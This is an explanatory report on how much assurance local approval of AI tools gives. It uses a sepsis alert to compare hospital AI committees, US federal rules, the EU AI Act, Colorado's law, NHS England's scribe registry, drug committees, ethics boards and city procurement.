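# Local approval of AI tools by hospitals, public agencies and other institutions, and how much assurance it gives

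## What is local approval of an AI tool, and what would count as assurance?

Local approval of an AI tool is an institution's decision, under its own procedure, that its staff may use the tool. Hospitals make such decisions about software that reads scans, drafts clinical notes or predicts which patients will deteriorate. Public agencies make them about software that sorts correspondence, summarizes responses to a consultation or picks out cases for an official to review. The AI committee is the group inside the institution that reviews these tools before they go live, and sometimes afterwards.

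Central approval is a decision by one body, such as a national regulator, that binds or informs everyone who uses the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes such decisions about medical devices, and has cleared more than 1,200 AI tools, most of them for medical imaging, according to *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal JAMA. The FDA does not regulate many other tools, including scheduling and billing software and some programs that advise doctors. For those, the hospital's own decision may be the only one. Hospitals also decide whether to use a cleared device, so a tool can go through both central and local approval.

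Outsiders rarely observe a local approval. Many rely on audits on request, in which the institution keeps records of its review and an outside body sees them only when it asks. A patient or regulator who hears that "the hospital approved it" therefore has to judge how much assurance that approval gives.

### One sepsis alert, two hospitals

Suppose a vendor offers the same sepsis alert to a 60-bed rural hospital and an 800-bed university hospital. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's harmful response to an infection, and it is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. The alert scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and warns staff when the score passes a threshold. Each hospital decides for itself whether to switch it on.

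The two hospitals are invented, but their situation is common. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, reported that 95 health care organizations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025, and that more than 100 organizations still used the first (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). By the size bands in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the rural hospital is small (under 100 beds) and the university hospital is large (400 or more).

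At the university hospital, the alert goes to an intake office and then to data scientists. UChicago Medicine has a similar process, which triages every submission by risk before evaluation begins (Dyrda, 2026, *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product*). At the rural hospital, let us say, the chief medical officer, a pharmacist and the IT manager go through the vendor's slides at their monthly meeting, and both hospitals approve the alert.

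The university hospital may have done a local validation first, which means testing the tool on its own data and in its own workflow. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes an example at Mass General Brigham, a health system with nine acute care hospitals. Over five and a half months in 2024, Epic's second model scored adult patients across 198,494 hospital visits. The system stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, and the researchers afterwards compared them with who had developed sepsis.

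A hospital makes a false approval when it approves a tool that is unsafe or does not work for the intended use. The first version of Epic's sepsis model looks like an example. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* recounts that hundreds of hospitals used the model before an outside test found an AUROC of 0.63, far below the advertised figure. The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

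### Four claims that an approval might support

Someone who hears of the two approvals could conclude that the hospital followed a procedure, that the alert works in general, that it works for this hospital's patients, or that it will keep working. One of these can easily be true while another is false, so each needs its own evidence.

A hospital needs documents to show that it followed a procedure: a policy that existed beforehand, a completed form, minutes, and the names of the people who decided. These are easy to produce and inspect, but an outsider learns very little about the alert from them. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification in the responsible use of AI. Its standards range from governance and data management to monitoring and staff training, according to Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for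 Health Care* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* also reports that the program does not validate or certify individual products, so a hospital could earn the certificate while running a bad alert. Researchers on auditing separate process audits from audits of the technology, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" only for the two together. Yorke's *Beyond accuracy* (2026), based on 37 UK and EU documents, makes the same point about public services, that a requirement to check does not establish that the checks work.

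Showing that the alert works in general requires testing it on patients from several hospitals that had no part in building it. Wong and colleagues did this for Epic's second model, using 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These results are respectable, and better than the first version's at every site. A good result at one hospital would not have shown that the model works elsewhere, since a model can rely on practices specific to the place that supplied its data. The review *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* warns against treating strong local results as evidence that a model will work at other hospitals.

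"Works" can also mean either that an alert picks out the right patients or that patients do better because of it, and the first can be true without the second. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model improves outcomes, and they think it is open to serious bias because it identified patients from billing codes. That study, a before-and-after comparison, found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis. The FDA can clear a tool without evidence that it improves patients' outcomes.

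Whether the alert works for this hospital's patients is a separate question, and the four-system study found large differences between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, after each had tuned its own copy of the model. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than it expected. Depending on the site, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis.

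Part of that spread is arithmetic. Let *s* be the share of sepsis cases that the alert catches, *c* the share of other patients whom it correctly leaves alone, and *p* the share of all patients who have sepsis. Then the share of flagged patients who really have it is

*s* × *p* ÷ [*s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)].

At Oregon Health & Science University, *s* was 0.60, *c* was 0.88 and *p* was 6.4%, so about 26% of alarms would be real cases. Dutta and colleagues found that 0.9% of patients had sepsis at two critical access hospitals (a US category of very small, mostly rural hospitals). If the alert performed equally well at a hospital with that rate, only about 4% of alarms would be real, or one in 23. In practice *s* and *c* would also change, and Wong and colleagues found that the model performed better at sites with less sepsis, so this is an illustration, not a forecast for the rural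 hospital. It shows why a committee cannot simply copy a number from someone else's study.

An alert's performance also depends on workflow. Epic's second model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count has come back. For this reason, 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory had no reliable score in that hour, so the same software gives a weaker alert at a hospital whose laboratory is slow at night. Measured accuracy also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues scored one set of predictions against three official definitions and got AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. Evidence for the local claim therefore means a test on the hospital's own patients, with its own laboratory and staff, against a definition of sepsis that it chose in advance.

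On the day of approval, there is no evidence yet for the last claim, that the alert will go on working. Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time because patients, practice, data or the software have changed. Dutta and colleagues checked for it weekly and found none, but over less than six months and with the model frozen. Developers can update a sepsis algorithm weekly, as Handler (2025) points out in *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails*. At the start, a committee can have a plan that sets out who watches which number, how often, and what result means switching the alert off. After that, the committee needs continuing evidence, which is why the *Nature Medicine* letter *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) argues for repeated local validation.

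### What makes a check informative

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim about a tool, based on evidence that someone could check. Its structure is clearest in engineering for high-stakes systems, where *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) divides it into three parts: a claim, the evidence, and an argument for why evidence gathered under particular conditions applies to the system in actual use. People tend to skip the argument. The rural committee has a claim (the alert will help our patients) and evidence (the vendor's slides), but no argument connecting them.

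Assurance also comes in degrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models, recommends giving each audit an explicit assurance level, so that readers know how far to rely on it and which assumptions are untested. Hospital approvals could carry a similar label, because approval alone doesn't show whether the decision was based on a silent trial or a slide deck.

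A check raises confidence in a claim only if its evidence concerns that claim. For example, Yorke used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions that British members of parliament had put to the prime minister into 21 policy topics, under eight reasonable setups. Accuracy, measured against human coders, was nearly the same under every setup, from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels under different setups. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, the accuracy of the default setup rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed. The 79.0% is correct for those questions, but it would mislead an agency that needed to know the accuracy on all 1,200.

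Assurance also depends on who does the checking. Capture is influence that leads reviewers to serve a seller, or their own institution, rather than the people the review exists to protect. It can happen without a bribe. For example, a chief medical officer who has already promised the board a sepsis program is likely to read the vendor's slides generously. Guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, advises health systems to ask vendors how they validated a tool and whether they can validate it locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. Those are the right questions, but the answers come from the vendor. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a review process for AI failures, modeled on the meetings where doctors discuss deaths and errors, and assigns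 it to an authority independent of both AI development and vendor relationships.

Checkers also need to be somewhat independent of one another. On 191 questions, all eight of Yorke's setups chose the same label, and it differed from the human coders' choice. All eight ran on the same model, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. If the rural hospital and the university hospital both rely on the vendor's own study, their two approvals amount to one piece of evidence.

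Finally, the committee must be able to refuse tools, and must refuse unsound ones more often than sound ones. The odds that an approved tool is sound equal the odds before review multiplied by the ratio of the share of sound tools the committee approves to the share of unsound tools it approves. If 70% of the tools on offer are sound, and a committee approves 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the rest, an outsider can be about 71% confident that an approved tool is sound, barely more than without the review. If the committee approves 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the rest, that figure rises to 87.5%. Refusals alone don't show that a review adds assurance, since a committee that refused half of all tools at random would leave the odds unchanged. Where the contract is already signed, or the vendor has built the tool into the record system and staff need only turn it on, the committee may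 never have been able to refuse.

### Four tests for local review

The main reason to leave approval to the institution is that an AI tool's performance depends on where it is used. In *Enabling collaborative governance of medical AI*, Price, Sendak and colleagues (2023) call for both central and local governance because care, patients and system performance differ between settings. The main worry is that this creates thousands of reviewers with very unequal abilities. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* notes that, of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, 61% check accuracy locally and 44% check for bias, and that hospitals with more resources do so more often than rural ones. Four tests help judge how much assurance local approval can give.

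Consistency means that similar institutions with similar evidence reach similar decisions. The rural and the university hospital may rightly disagree about the alert if their patients differ. But if they disagree because of who happened to sit on the committee, an approval reflects the committee's membership and is weak evidence about the alert. Agreement does not prove correctness, as Yorke's 191 questions show, so consistency is necessary for assurance but far from sufficient.

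Outside influence means influence from sellers, funders and the institution's own ambitions. The more these sway a decision, the more similar the approval rates for sound and unsound tools become, and the less assurance an approval gives.

Reviewers have capacity if they have the staff, data, money and time to test the claim they are approving. Mass General Brigham trained its copy of the sepsis model on about 250,000 of its own hospital visits, while a 60-bed hospital may see too few sepsis cases to judge the alert. Outsiders can easily miss this gap because a written policy looks the same whether or not the reviewers have that capacity. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) reports that existing guidance on public-sector AI often calls for human review but provides no way to confirm that there are qualified reviewers with the power to override the system.

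Auditability is whether an outsider could reconstruct the decision and check it. An audit on request depends entirely on this, because the outside body arrives late and sees only what the institution wrote down. Minutes that record only a yes vote show little more than that a meeting took place. Yorke proposes a short assurance record that would provide more evidence, though nobody has yet tested whether it helps. It would list the intended use, the exact version and setup tested, the cases included and left out, the results, the person responsible, the findings that would trigger further action, and anything that had not been tested.

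## Which rules leave the decision to local institutions?

In the United States, most federal rules on hospital AI apply to the companies that sell the software. No federal agency has to approve a hospital's decision to use a tool. How much the hospital must find out for itself therefore depends on what sellers have to prove or disclose, and two federal agencies narrowed those requirements in 2026.

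### Which AI the FDA reviews

The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that reads scans or analyzes a heart tracing. In 2016 Congress took administrative software out of that category. It also took out decision support, meaning software that advises clinicians, provided that a program meets four conditions:

- It does not process or analyze a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or monitor.
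- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The seller is the first to judge whether its program meets these conditions. A company that concludes its program meets all four can sell it without telling the FDA, so nobody has a full list of the tools that stay out of review this way.

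The FDA publishes guidance on how it interprets the conditions, but sellers can disagree. In its 2022 guidance, the agency read the exclusion narrowly. It counted software as a device if the software gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it warned of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. Epic nevertheless sold the first version of its sepsis model without FDA clearance.

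The FDA's January 2026 guidance is more permissive. The agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against a program that recommends a single option, as long as only that option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Such a program is still legally a device, and the FDA could change this policy. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) argued in a letter to the health department that this narrower enforcement made other federal transparency rules more important.

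It is hard to say whether the sepsis alert counts as a medical device. It uses the patient's record rather than an image, but a clinician with minutes to act may have no time to review the basis for a score. Neither the rural hospital nor the university hospital has to settle the question before switching the alert on, because device law applies mainly to the maker.

### Source attributes, from HTI-1 to HTI-5

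The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, runs a certification program for electronic health record software. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software for a Medicare reporting program. According to ONC (2025), 96% of hospitals had a certified record system in 2021. A condition of certification therefore reaches almost every hospital in the country.

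ONC used this power in its HTI-1 rule, which it finalized in December 2023 and published in the Federal Register in January 2024. Among other changes, the rule revised the certification criterion for software that supports clinical decisions (ONC, 2024). From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to make 31 source attributes available to its users. People often called this information a model card or a nutrition label.

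For a sepsis alert, the label would name the developer and whoever funded the work. It would describe the output, the intended patients and users, and the uses the developer warned against. It would cover the training data, the steps the developer took to make the tool fair, any outside validation, performance figures, and the plan for monitoring and updates. Developers also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied.

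HTI-1 had limits as a source of assurance. It set no minimum accuracy, and it let developers state that information was not available for several items, including outside validation. It covered the tools that a record developer supplied with its own product, so a hospital that bought a separate program from another company might get no label. Even a full label could support only the claim that the alert works in general. The label helped a committee compare the patients in the vendor's tests with its own patients and see which tests the vendor had not done.

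The requirement lasted less than two years. In December 2025 ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final version, released on October 26, 2026, removed 14 criteria and revised seven (Vaidya 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC kept basic privacy and security requirements that it had planned to drop, but still removed source attributes and the risk management duty. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's notice to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The old requirement stands until then, and afterwards developers may keep the labels voluntarily.

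ONC explained its reasoning most fully in the proposal. Developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information during care. ONC knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. It also knew of no hospital that had removed a bad algorithm, or tested an algorithm on local data, because of the rule. HTI-1 had come with an estimate that better choices of sepsis model would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but ONC concluded that such benefits were not appearing.

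It also thought the rule unfair because certified developers had to publish labels while other companies selling similar AI did not. It cited the burden on innovation and a 2025 executive order on removing barriers to AI. The final rule kept much of this reasoning and added that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health AI blog.

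Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports projected savings of $1.55 billion, based on about $108 million a year continuing indefinitely, discounted at 7%. That figure covers the whole rule, so we can't tell from it how much the labels cost.

Nonalgorithmic reports that most people who commented on the labels opposed removing them, with some objecting that ONC had considered the wrong readers. AMIA argued that a nurse might never open a model card, but the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams would read it before the tool went live. It added that health systems already ask prospective vendors for model cards. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Comments on ASTP/ONC Health Care Technology Interoperability Proposed Rule* (2026) reports that hospitals considered the criterion one of the few transparency standards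 that helped them buy and introduce AI.

The most direct evidence came from an investigation by California's attorney general, who in August 2022 began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. The California Department of Justice (2026) told the agency that many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally could not see how the vendor had built its model because it treated the details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but reported no internal check on whether that reduced bias.

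The objection answers ONC's point about busy clinicians well. One committee can read a label on behalf of hundreds of staff, so the number of bedside readers is a poor measure of its use. The objection is weaker on benefits. The hospital association named no tool that a hospital had refused because of its label. California's inquiry began more than two years before the labels appeared, so it is evidence that hospitals needed the information but not that the labels supplied it. AMIA itself said nobody yet had enough experience to judge, and it asked ONC what literature or monitoring supported its conclusion. The labels had been in use for only about a year, so the lack of published evidence was weak support for either side. California suggested revising the labels if providers found them hard to use, which would have kept the question open.

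The FDA leaves decision support alone partly on the condition that a clinician can review the basis for the advice, while ONC dropped the labels partly because clinicians do not have time to look at them. The two kinds of information overlap but are not identical, since a clinician may see why an alert flagged one patient without knowing how the vendor tested the alert. Still, if ONC is right that clinicians lack the time, the FDA's condition gives less protection than it seems to.

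After December 28, a hospital that wants the 31 items has to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing them into the purchase contract and requiring them again at every model update. This should be easier for the university hospital, which has lawyers and a large account, than for the 60-bed hospital. AMIA worried more generally that developers could unbundle functions that certification used to guarantee and sell them as extras that small providers cannot afford. Voluntary labels may fill some of the gap. The California Department of Justice counted 36 health systems where the Coalition for Health AI had introduced its own model card in 2025.

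The nondiscrimination rule that ONC pointed to, which falls under the Affordable Care Act, does require hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk that these tools lead to discrimination. The health department's civil rights office can investigate. A hospital could meet this duty and still use a sepsis alert that misses half of the cases in every group.

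### What the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend

Professional guidance covers more of the hospital's own work. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI, with seven elements:

1. AI policies and a governance structure
2. patient privacy and transparency
3. data security and data use protections
4. ongoing quality monitoring
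5. voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events
6. risk and bias assessment
7. education and training

All seven elements are voluntary, and a hospital can ignore them without losing its accreditation. They describe what a sensible program contains but leave the hospital to decide who sits on the committee, which tools count as high risk, how accurate an alert must be, how many false alarms are acceptable, and when to switch the alert off. The rural hospital and the university hospital could both follow the guidance in good faith and set quite different standards for the same product.

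Some of this freedom is reasonable. A three-person committee cannot run the same process as a large academic center, and a national accuracy threshold would make little sense when the share of patients with sepsis varies so much between hospitals.

### US federal agencies review themselves

A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs works under different rules because it belongs to a federal agency. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memoranda M-25-21, which governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, which governs how they buy it. Neither applies to private, state or city institutions.

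M-25-21 focuses on high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effects on people's rights or safety. It lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including many in health care, but each agency decides for itself and may conclude that a particular listed use does not meet the definition.

Before using a high-impact tool, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. It must then monitor the tool, train the people who operate it, keep suitable human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and take feedback from users. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these minimum practices and had to stop using high-impact tools that did not comply. Small, time-limited pilots can be exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies and tracks them.

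The Chief AI Officer can also waive a minimum practice, but only with a written, system-specific finding that the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer tracks waivers and reports them to OMB. The public gets an annual inventory of the agency's AI uses and summaries of its waivers, but usually not the underlying tests and assessments. The list of checks is fixed and a named person is responsible for exceptions, but approval is still local because the officer works for the agency whose tools are under review, often alongside the people who want them.

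Under M-25-22, agencies do some of the work earlier, when they write the contract. The terms should let them test and monitor what they buy, keep control of their data, and avoid dependence on one vendor. The memo does not cover AI features inside common commercial products, such as a word processor.

Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance, shows that an agency can find problems with its AI vendors without telling the public. Nonalgorithmic recounts that in the first three months, the Medicare agency sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. Outsiders learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records, releasing a second set in October 2026. In Texas, the AI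 approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so clinicians overturned about 58% of the cases the AI had not approved (22 of every 38).

### Regimes that rest on records

Several newer regimes let an institution or seller assess its own AI if it keeps records that an authority may request. The European Union, Colorado and the English health service each have a version, at different stages of readiness.

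Under the EU AI Act, most high-risk uses on the Act's main list, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits, need no outside approval before sale. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, checks it against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and enters the system in an EU database. It keeps the technical file for ten years and gives it to a national authority on a reasoned request. A provider can also conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it does only a narrow preparatory task. It must document that conclusion and give the document to an authority on request.

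Under the Act, an institution that uses the system is a deployer. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies, and some private bodies that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and report the result to the authority.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Medical devices are in the second group. EU device law already requires most diagnostic software to be checked by a notified body, an independent organization that a government has authorized to assess products. A sepsis alert would therefore usually need an outside check before sale in Europe, but a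 tool that ranks benefit claims would not.

Colorado's 2024 AI law went further than any other US state's, but the state later pulled back. The law would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management program, complete impact assessments, keep the records for three years and give them to the attorney general within 90 days of a request. It largely exempted health care providers covered by federal privacy law when the AI's recommendation took effect only if a clinician acted on it, so even in its original form it would have done little about sepsis alerts.

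The legislature first delayed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law starts on January 1, 2027. It drops the impact assessments and instead requires businesses to tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them, explain adverse outcomes, and offer human review. Businesses must still keep compliance records, and the attorney general enforces the law. An official who checks those records in 2027 should therefore be able to see whether people received notices, but may find no assessment of whether the tool worked.

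In January 2026, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, opened a national registry of suppliers of AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Suppliers certify for themselves that they meet requirements on clinical safety, data protection and technology. NHS England expects a scribe that summarizes consultations to be registered as at least a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class, but in Britain the manufacturer of a Class I device generally declares its own compliance too. A hospital that picks a supplier from the registry could therefore be relying on two declarations from the same company.

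Even with the registry, each NHS organization has to carry out its own clinical safety and data protection assessments and decide whether the scribe suits its clinics. For a small general practice, the registry mostly shortens the list of products to consider. It does not measure how often a scribe leaves out an allergy or invents a symptom.

The table compares these arrangements. "Who decides" refers to the decision to allow the tool's use, and the table also lists any important judgment a seller makes.

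| Regime | Who decides | On what evidence | Who may look afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The FDA, for sale; the hospital, for use | The maker's submission to the FDA, plus any local test | The FDA |
| US decision support outside device review | The seller, on whether it is exempt; the hospital, on use | What the seller supplies and the hospital collects; source attributes for tools in certified records until December 28, 2026 | The FDA, if it disputes the exemption; the civil rights office, on discrimination |
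| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | The hospital | Its own policies, risk assessments and monitoring | Nobody by default; the Joint Commission, if the hospital seeks certification |
| US federal agencies (M-25-21 and M-25-22) | The agency; its Chief AI Officer can waive practices | Testing and an impact assessment, for high-impact uses | OMB; the public sees inventories and waiver summaries |
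| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses (from December 2027) | The provider, on compliance; the deployer, on use | The provider's technical file; a rights assessment by some deployers | National authorities, on request |
| Colorado's replacement law (from January 2027) | The business or agency using the tool | Records of notices, explanations and human review | The state attorney general |
| NHS England's registry for AI scribes | The supplier, on listing; each NHS organization, on use | The supplier's self-certification, plus local safety and data protection assessments | NHS England and the device and data protection regulators |

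## How do drug committees, ethics boards, public buyers and AI committees reach a decision?

Long before AI, hospitals chose which drugs to stock, research institutions reviewed studies on people, and cities checked products before buying them. AI committees borrow from all three procedures, but they work under different conditions, and some borrowed steps give less assurance when applied to AI.

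### Drug committees

A drug committee, or pharmacy and therapeutics committee, decides which medicines go on a hospital's formulary, the list of drugs the hospital stocks and lets its staff prescribe. In 1965 the organization that is now the Joint Commission began requiring hospitals to have an active drug committee to be accredited. *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021) sets out how the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) thinks such a committee should work.

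The voting members of a hospital drug committee are usually physicians, other prescribers, pharmacists, nurses and administrators. UCSF Health in San Francisco has 15 voting members, who serve two-year terms, according to the UCSF Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter. ASHP wants every voting member to declare conflicts of interest. Some hospitals keep people with conflicts off the committee, while others let them speak but not vote on the drug involved.

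A clinician who wants the drug starts the process. The guidelines say that the clinician, not a company representative, should complete the application and disclose any financial ties to drug companies or insurers. The committee then gets a drug monograph, a review in a standard format that covers need, effectiveness, safety and cost. Its author should support each statement with a reference or label it as opinion, and give randomized trials more weight than case reports. Manufacturers offer their own dossiers, which ASHP tells committees to treat with great caution.

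Cleveland Clinic's *Keys to Developing a System-Wide Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee* describes how one large health system reviews a drug. Pharmacy staff write a monograph on the drug. A panel of specialists, for example in transplant medicine, reads it at a quarterly meeting and makes a recommendation. The system-wide committee then votes to add the drug, reject it, or add it with restrictions. The review takes three to six months. Regional hospitals can tighten the decision, for instance by not stocking a drug that their patients don't need, but they cannot loosen it.

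A drug committee can approve a drug for only some uses. For example, it can reserve a chemotherapy drug for oncologists, or allow a muscle-paralyzing drug only in operating rooms and intensive care. A doctor whose patient needs a drug that is not on the approved list can ask for an exception, and the committee should look for patterns in these requests.

ASHP recommends evaluating newly added drugs after 6 to 12 months, especially those that staff could easily misuse. The committee should also review the hospital's own medication errors and reports of harm from elsewhere, which are useful because hospitals across the country give the same drugs. If adding a drug turns out to have been a mistake, the committee can restrict or remove it.

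Practice can differ from these recommendations. In *Drug formulary decision-making*, Schiff, Tripathi and colleagues (2019) recorded three drug committees for a year, covering 26 meetings and 24 proposals to add a drug. They sorted 1,093 transcript segments into seven topics: need, effectiveness, safety, potential for misuse, cost, the committee's decision-making, and how the hospital would put the drug to use.

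Effectiveness took up the most discussion, followed by need, logistics and cost. All three drug committees spent roughly half as much time on safety as on effectiveness, and much more time on logistics than on safety. Schiff and colleagues found no systematic or reproducible approach. The topics varied from drug to drug, and members sometimes pursued side issues.

Three committees are too few to represent thousands, and minutes of discussion are a crude measure of attention. Members may have said little about safety because the monograph covered it, or because the FDA had already judged the drug safe enough to sell. An AI committee often has no such judgment to rely on. If its members also talked mostly about benefits and logistics, they could approve a sepsis alert without anyone having examined the alert's harms closely. The study also suggests that using a standard form does not make discussions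 uniform, even in committees with decades of practice.

### Ethics boards

An ethics board, known in US law as an institutional review board, must approve research on people before it starts. The main federal rule, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Institutions promise in writing to follow it.

A board needs at least five members. One must be a scientist, one must have mainly nonscientific concerns, and one must have no tie to the institution, personally or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions but may not otherwise take part in its review. The board can invite outside experts, who don't vote.

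The researcher submits the study plan and the proposed consent form, and the risk determines how closely the board looks. The rule defines minimal risk as no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. It has three levels of review:

- **Exempt.** Certain categories fall outside most of the rule, such as anonymous surveys, ordinary classroom research and some analyses of existing records. A few still need a limited check on privacy.
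- **Expedited.** The chair or an experienced member can approve minimal-risk research of a kind on a federal list, or minor changes to an approved study. This reviewer can't refuse a study. Only the full board can do that.
- **Full board.** A majority of members must attend, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favor.

To approve a study that needs full or expedited review, the board must find that it meets every one of these criteria:

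1. The study minimizes risks to participants.
2. The risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge.
3. The selection of participants is fair.
4. Researchers will seek informed consent, except where the rule allows a waiver.
5. They will document that consent, or have a valid waiver.
6. Where appropriate, they will monitor the data to keep participants safe.
7. Where appropriate, they will protect privacy and confidentiality.

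The board must also require extra safeguards when participants, such as children or prisoners, are vulnerable to pressure. Other federal agencies have adopted the same rule. The Justice Department's version still had the same criteria in July 2026, according to *Criteria for IRB approval of research* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. Research outside federal control can follow other standards. The University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations* (2026) allows its board to adapt the criteria for minimal-risk studies that no federal agency funds or regulates. Boards that apply the same criteria can still disagree about a study because words such as "reasonable" leave a lot to judgment.

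An ethics board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. Hospital executives can block a study the board approved but cannot approve one it refused, so the board has a firmer veto than many AI committees.

After approval, the board reviews most full-board studies at least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains. Researchers need its permission to change a study, unless they must act at once to remove a hazard. The board can send someone to watch how researchers obtain consent, and it can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. Any suspension must be reported promptly, with reasons, to the institution and the federal department.

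The institution keeps minutes that show who attended, how many voted each way, why the ethics board required changes, and how it settled disputes. The institution must keep records of a completed study for at least three years and let federal officials inspect them.

### Public buyers

Eslami, Heidari and colleagues (2025), in *Procuring Public-Sector AI*, interviewed 19 employees of small, medium and large US cities and used their experience to write a guide for local governments. One of their examples is a tool that finds potholes in footage from street cameras. Staff can raise questions about AI at several points in such a purchase through procurement review, the checks a public body makes before buying.

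Assessment can start when a department identifies a need, before any vendor is involved. If it wants to find potholes faster, for example, staff can ask whether cameras would invade people's privacy and whether the tool would work as well on old roads as on new ones. San José has a template for this kind of assessment.

The process starts when a department asks to make a purchase. In one city that researchers studied, the employee ticks a box in the ordinary purchasing software if the product involves AI, and the software sends the request to trained reviewers. This takes little extra work, but it depends on the employee knowing that the product contains AI.

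San José sends proposals for review to specialists in privacy, AI, cybersecurity and IT architecture, and its chief privacy officer runs the risk analysis. Tempe, Arizona, requires its IT staff to complete an AI review for every acquisition. When Tempe's public safety department wanted a computer vision tool, the city brought its chief diversity officer into the assessment to speak for minority residents and help write limits on the tool's use.

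Cities that cannot study every tool sort them by risk. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, suggests judging risk by whether people can opt out and how badly the tool could hurt them. Its handbook lets staff approve minimal-risk tools without further review.

**Solicitation and contract.** The city can ask bidders to disclose any AI, and California publishes sample wording for doing so. In the contract, the city can require the vendor to announce new AI features and let the city decline them. For the pothole tool, it could also require separate results for each neighborhood and cameras that don't capture pedestrians. Many cities were still working out such terms when Eslami and colleagues interviewed them.

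Once the tool is running, the contract determines much of what the city can do if the tool fails. If the contract promises equal performance across neighborhoods, the city can point to that promise when the tool misses potholes in poorer ones, but if it promises only working software, the vendor may already have delivered everything it owes. The guide recommends continued monitoring, and public involvement for tools that could affect people's rights. Many of the cities worried that public involvement would create legal risks and take staff time.

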